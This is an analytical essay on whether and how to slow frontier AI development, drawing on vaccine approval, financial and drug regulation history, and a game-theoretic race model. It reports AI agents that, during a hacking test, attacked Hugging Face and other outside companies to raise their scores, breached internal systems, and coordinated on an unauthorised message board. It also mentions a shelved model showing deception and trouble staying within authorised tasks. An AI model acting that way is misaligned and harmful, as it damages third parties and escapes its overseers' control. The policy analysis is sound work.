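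AI's benefits could be enormous too, so the size of the possible disaster doesn't settle whether to wait. If a good product saved 100,000 lives a year and a bad one killed 500,000, the one-year review would again save lives on balance only if the chance of a bad product were above 20%. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. For AI, the most doubtful number in the example is the 80% of bad products that the review is assumed to catch, because nobody knows how many dangerous models a review would catch. If it caught none, waiting would delay the benefits without preventing any harm.

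### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Drug companies usually wait for the results of one stage before they pay for the next, because most drugs fail. Much of that waiting protects the company's money without making patients safer. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, risked public money instead.

Moderna began its Phase 3 trial in July 2020 while researchers were still following volunteers from Phase 1. Manufacturers prepared factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The trials were still large, and Moderna's had about 30,000 volunteers. The first authorisation came 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

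Some of the money went to waste. The government ordered vaccines from AstraZeneca and Sanofi that never went on sale in the United States, and contamination at a Baltimore factory ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But the gain was far larger, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated vaccine approval had "unprecedented net benefits". That supports Peltzman's point that months of delay matter, but the companies saved those months without giving up the large trials that he thought cost too much.

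| What shortened vaccine development | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Overlapping stages | Testing early versions of a model during training |
| Factories built before results | Data centres built before anyone knows what the next model can do |
| Guaranteed purchases | Government contracts for every developer whose model passes agreed tests |

Testing models during training is the most promising of these, although the finished model may behave differently from the version tested. Developers already build data centres in advance, but mostly with investors' money, so an idle one adds to the pressure to release something. Guaranteed contracts would reduce the losses from finishing second, but they would have to be very large to matter because AI companies already have plenty of customers.

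Operation Warp Speed also depended on a trial that everyone accepted as a fair test of a vaccine. AI has no such test, so a government that copied only the three methods in the table would mostly speed up the race.

### What AI companies have given up so far

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned. The cost of developing GPT-6.1 Astra is not public.

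Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

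The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. Anthropic postponed one training run and carried on with other research. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment, which could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. If the forecast is right, the public has also lost very little, because the benefits of better AI should arrive only slightly later.

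Making a company wait before it uses each new model for AI research would have a larger effect, because the delay would recur with every improvement. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for any much stronger model. Lifland gives these median forecasts:

| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
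|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecast for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies even to small improvements. Lifland supports the idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

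### How much slower would be worthwhile?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much three developers would slow down if one rule bound them all. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers put half their computing into research on more capable AI and 5% into safety. They get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

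Delay helps in this model because safety research continues while capabilities advance more slowly. An extra year of safety research makes every later stage about 64% less dangerous. But a slower developer also spends more months exposed to the dangers of its existing systems. With both effects counted, one more month at racing speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

That isn't enough to make a developer slow down alone. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−H). If V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, a racing developer accepts the month only when

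V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, nobody gains a head start and the developers count all the danger, so the threshold is only r, or 0.25%.

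Gan chose κ to make the developers race at the assumed speed, so the calculation can't prove that the prize is what drives real companies. But it shows how much they could gain by slowing down together. The last column of the table applies Gan's discount rate to the developers' combined stake.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to the developers (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
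| Race | 18 months | 75% | 1 |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% | 2.1 |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% | 3.3 |

If just one developer slowed to the unlimited rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. If all three raised the share of their spending that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting speed, they would race faster and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

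The case for a long delay is weaker if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% risk at full speed, Gan's formulas give a period of about 48 months under a common rule. This lowers the risk to 3.8% but raises the developers' expected value by only about 19%. The result also depends on safety research making later models safer. If the research didn't, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down.

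Gan counts only the developers' stakes, which leaves out patients waiting for cures and the public's losses in a catastrophe. If AI at the end of the period would prevent 10 million deaths a year, the 51 extra months under the unlimited rule would lead to about 42 million deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that delay would save more lives on average than it lost as long as it cut the risk by more than about half a percentage point. In Gan's main case, it cuts the risk by 69 points. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the same cut would save about 690,000 lives on average, and the delay would lose about 60 times that many.

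## Do rules come only after a disaster?

A rule that slows every developer together could be worth a great deal, but a government still has to pass it. Many people think governments restrain a race only after a catastrophe. For AI that would be a grim lesson, because some catastrophes would leave nobody able to write the rule. The history of medicines, banks and nuclear weapons gives this view plenty of support:

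| Disaster or scare | Rule that followed | Time between | Did a draft already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bank failures, from late 1930 | Federal deposit insurance, June 1933 | 2½ years | Yes, members of Congress had introduced about 150 such proposals since 1886 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Safety evidence before a drug's sale, June 1938 | 8 months | Partly, a 1933 bill without that requirement |
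| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years | No, India proposed a halt to testing a month later |
| Thalidomide, November 1961 | Proof that drugs work, October 1962 | 11 months | Yes, a 1961 bill mainly about drug prices |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | Partly, Americans had publicly suggested one by 1960 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months | Yes, voluntary guidelines from 1985 |
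| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months | Yes, advocates had pushed its main ideas for years |
| Lehman's bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 months | Partly, including a consumer agency proposed in 2007 |

Five of the eight rules arrived within a year, and in each case someone had already worked out at least part of the rule. No one had done so for the test ban, which took the longest, but it also needed rival powers to agree, so the lack of a draft can't explain the whole delay. These cases include only disasters that led to rules, so we can't tell from them how many disasters led to none.

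### The bill that waited five years

In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers describes helping to draft the American drug bill in the spring of 1933. Drug makers fought it, as did apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate. Newspapers that depended on drug advertising mostly ignored it. *The New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

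The early drafts did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Cavers thought a broad licensing system was politically impossible and doubted that the science was ready for one. He believed the elixir might have killed people even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland introduced that requirement before the end of the year, and a fuller version went into the main bill. But the apple growers persuaded a House committee to make the new regulations so easy to challenge in court that the agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators softened that clause days before the final vote.

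*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses this law to test the usual story that a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. Daniel Carpenter's wider work on the FDA gives much of the credit to the agency and its allies in Congress. According to Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, he points out that the elixir deaths got limited news coverage and that the FDA had long wanted more power. Cavers, by contrast, called the tragedy "directly responsible" for the new safety requirement. Both can be right, since the deaths led Congress to add the requirement to a bill that had already been in the works for five years.

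Thalidomide also suggests that the size of a disaster matters less than whether someone is ready to use it to push for new rules. The United States, with 17 known cases, changed its law within a year. West Germany, with thousands, tightened its drug law somewhat in 1964 but did not pass a law requiring full proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976.

### Are laws written in a crisis any good?

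A draft that is ready may still be the wrong one. Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), argues that Congress writes its major financial laws when it knows least about what went wrong. Voters want action, and advocates offer "off-the-rack" proposals designed for other problems. Congress then takes years to correct its mistakes. It took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 848 pages and required regulators to write 400 rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

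Romano recommends giving crisis laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to review them when it knows more. She would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out rules on a small scale. These measures would suit AI, where a rule can become outdated within a year. But an expiry date also gives companies a chance to kill a good rule after the public has lost interest, and banks have pushed hard for looser rules once a crisis has passed. Romano also calls Sarbanes-Oxley a failure, which seems too harsh, since the audit inspections it created have made auditors more willing to report problems.

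Crises do speed up lawmaking. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) examines 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Congress passed 10 of them during three financial crises or in the two years after each, which together covered 21 years, and 15 in the other 63 years. That is about one law every two years in the crisis periods and one every four years otherwise. The crisis laws also contained more regulation, although this effect was much weaker for one of the three crises.

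Other scholars put less weight on crises. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) traces seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections and a huge bank merger also set off reforms, and that Congress usually changed the advocates' proposals substantially before passing them. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranks laws by how often later documents cite them and finds that the pattern of laws following crises fits laws about stocks and bonds well but banking laws far less. Romano objects to the paper's choice of laws, but even on Romano's own count, most important banking laws did not need a crisis, so people who want AI rules have little reason to wait for one.

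### The near-collapse that led to looser rules

In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its investors' money. It also had enormous positions in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When its bets went wrong that September, the New York Fed brought together the fund's main lenders, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse.

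Brooksley Born, who ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), began studying the risks of privately traded derivatives in May 1998, months before the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. On 30 September, the chairmen of two congressional committees asked for a study of these derivatives. One of them, Richard Lugar, later told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the request came soon after the fund's near-collapse. On 1 October, Born told Congress that the episode should be a "wakeup call" (CFTC, 1998). But other financial regulators opposed her efforts, and that month Congress barred her agency from making new rules on the subject for several months.

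The following April, the heads of the four main financial regulators, including Born, published a joint report as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) named excessive borrowing as the main problem. The group also asked Congress for more power to collect information from companies connected to brokers, according to the General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management*.

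By November Born had left, and the same group, with two new members, unanimously recommended exempting most privately traded derivatives from the law her former agency enforced. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) warned that legal uncertainty could discourage innovation and drive business abroad, damaging American leadership. The industry had made the same argument, portraying itself as vulnerable to foreign competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*.

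Congress largely followed this advice. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (Jickling, 2003) records that members introduced the final bill on 14 December 2000 and passed it six days later as part of a large spending bill. The law also allowed clearing houses, which stand between traders and spread the losses if a trader fails. But it did not require traders to use them, and two years later most traders still dealt directly with each other.

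In 2008 the insurer AIG nearly failed because it had used such contracts to insure mortgage securities and could not pay what it owed. The government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. Then, 12 years after Born's warning, the Dodd-Frank Act required many derivatives to go through clearing houses.

The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management did so little damage to the public that people could draw opposite lessons from it. Born saw a market that could have brought down the financial system, while those who trusted the market could reply that private lenders had paid for the rescue.

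### Rules that came first

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came before most of the spread it was meant to prevent, but after people had seen what nuclear bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ireland proposed such an agreement at the United Nations in 1958, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Four countries have joined the nuclear powers since then, although Israel had probably built its first weapons by 1968.

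The 1938 law, passed after one disaster, limited another by letting Frances Kelsey hold thalidomide back while she asked for better evidence. A Cato Institute article objects that the FDA learned about the birth defects only when the public did. That is true, but the law's strength was that Kelsey did not have to predict the harm, because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

Biologists acted without a disaster. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and two years later the US government issued safety rules for the research it funded, although nobody was known to have been harmed. It helped that the scientists involved were few, depended on the same public funds and had hardly begun to compete commercially. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they have been competing commercially for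 years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. OpenAI then admitted that its own agents were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). The agents had been taking a hacking test and had attacked outside companies to raise their scores. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

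OpenAI had a smaller warning a few days earlier, but it did not prevent the larger attack. The agents overloaded one of the company's internal services and caused an outage, and staff found that the agents had compromised the service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

On 26 August OpenAI published a report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate one. OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. It promised tighter network security, more monitoring and a central team to handle incidents.

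Congress responded with questions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September, first reported by Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Also on 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) noted that lawmakers also seemed to be reacting to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

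Two days later Amodei cited the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Basu described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures, though its text allows for future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". If most of Washington agrees with Sacks, the accord may have made a law less likely.

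By early December, less than five months after the incident, Congress had passed no law in response. That is not yet slow, since the 1938 drug law passed eight months after the elixir deaths. But in 1938 Congress had one main bill to amend. Proposals for AI range from a duty of care to the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders announced that September, and their supporters disagree about what the law should do.

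### Can a small incident do the work of a large one?

Suppose there are ten small incidents on average for every catastrophe, and each small incident has a 10% chance of leading to a rule that would prevent the catastrophe. The rule then has a 50% chance of coming before the catastrophe. If better preparation raises the 10% to 30%, the 50% rises to 75%. In general, if there are *k* small incidents per catastrophe and each has a chance *p* of producing the rule, the rule comes first with probability *kp* / (1 + *kp*).

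Preparation helps less if there are few warnings. With only two small incidents per catastrophe, the same 30% gives the rule a 38% chance of arriving first. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it could get worse as models become more capable.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 changed how American reactors were regulated and run, even though it released little radiation and researchers have not confirmed any deaths from it. A presidential commission reported within seven months, and the federal nuclear regulator ordered changes to equipment and training. By the end of the year, the companies that ran reactors had created an institute to inspect each other's plants and share reports of problems. The regulator already had the power to shut reactors down, so it could act on what investigators found without waiting for a new law.

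A plane crash in 1974 showed airlines the danger of keeping warnings private. That autumn a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system through which pilots of every airline could report mistakes. Amodei has the same problem in mind when he urges every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

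For small AI incidents to lead to rules, governments need investigators who can start work at once and choose what to examine. In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered almost all the 240 gallons of elixir Massengill had distributed, even though their only legal ground for acting was a technicality. The outside investigators at OpenAI had to study the week the company chose.

Governments could also decide in advance how to respond to an incident. For example, if an AI system attacks an outside company's computers, a law could require its developer to stop similar tests until independent investigators have reported. Officials would then have less room to argue about whether a near miss proved that the danger was real or that the defences worked. But such a law would give developers a strong reason to hide incidents. The aviation system reduces that problem by sparing pilots some penalties if they report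 an unintentional violation within ten days, and an AI law could offer developers similar leniency for prompt reports.
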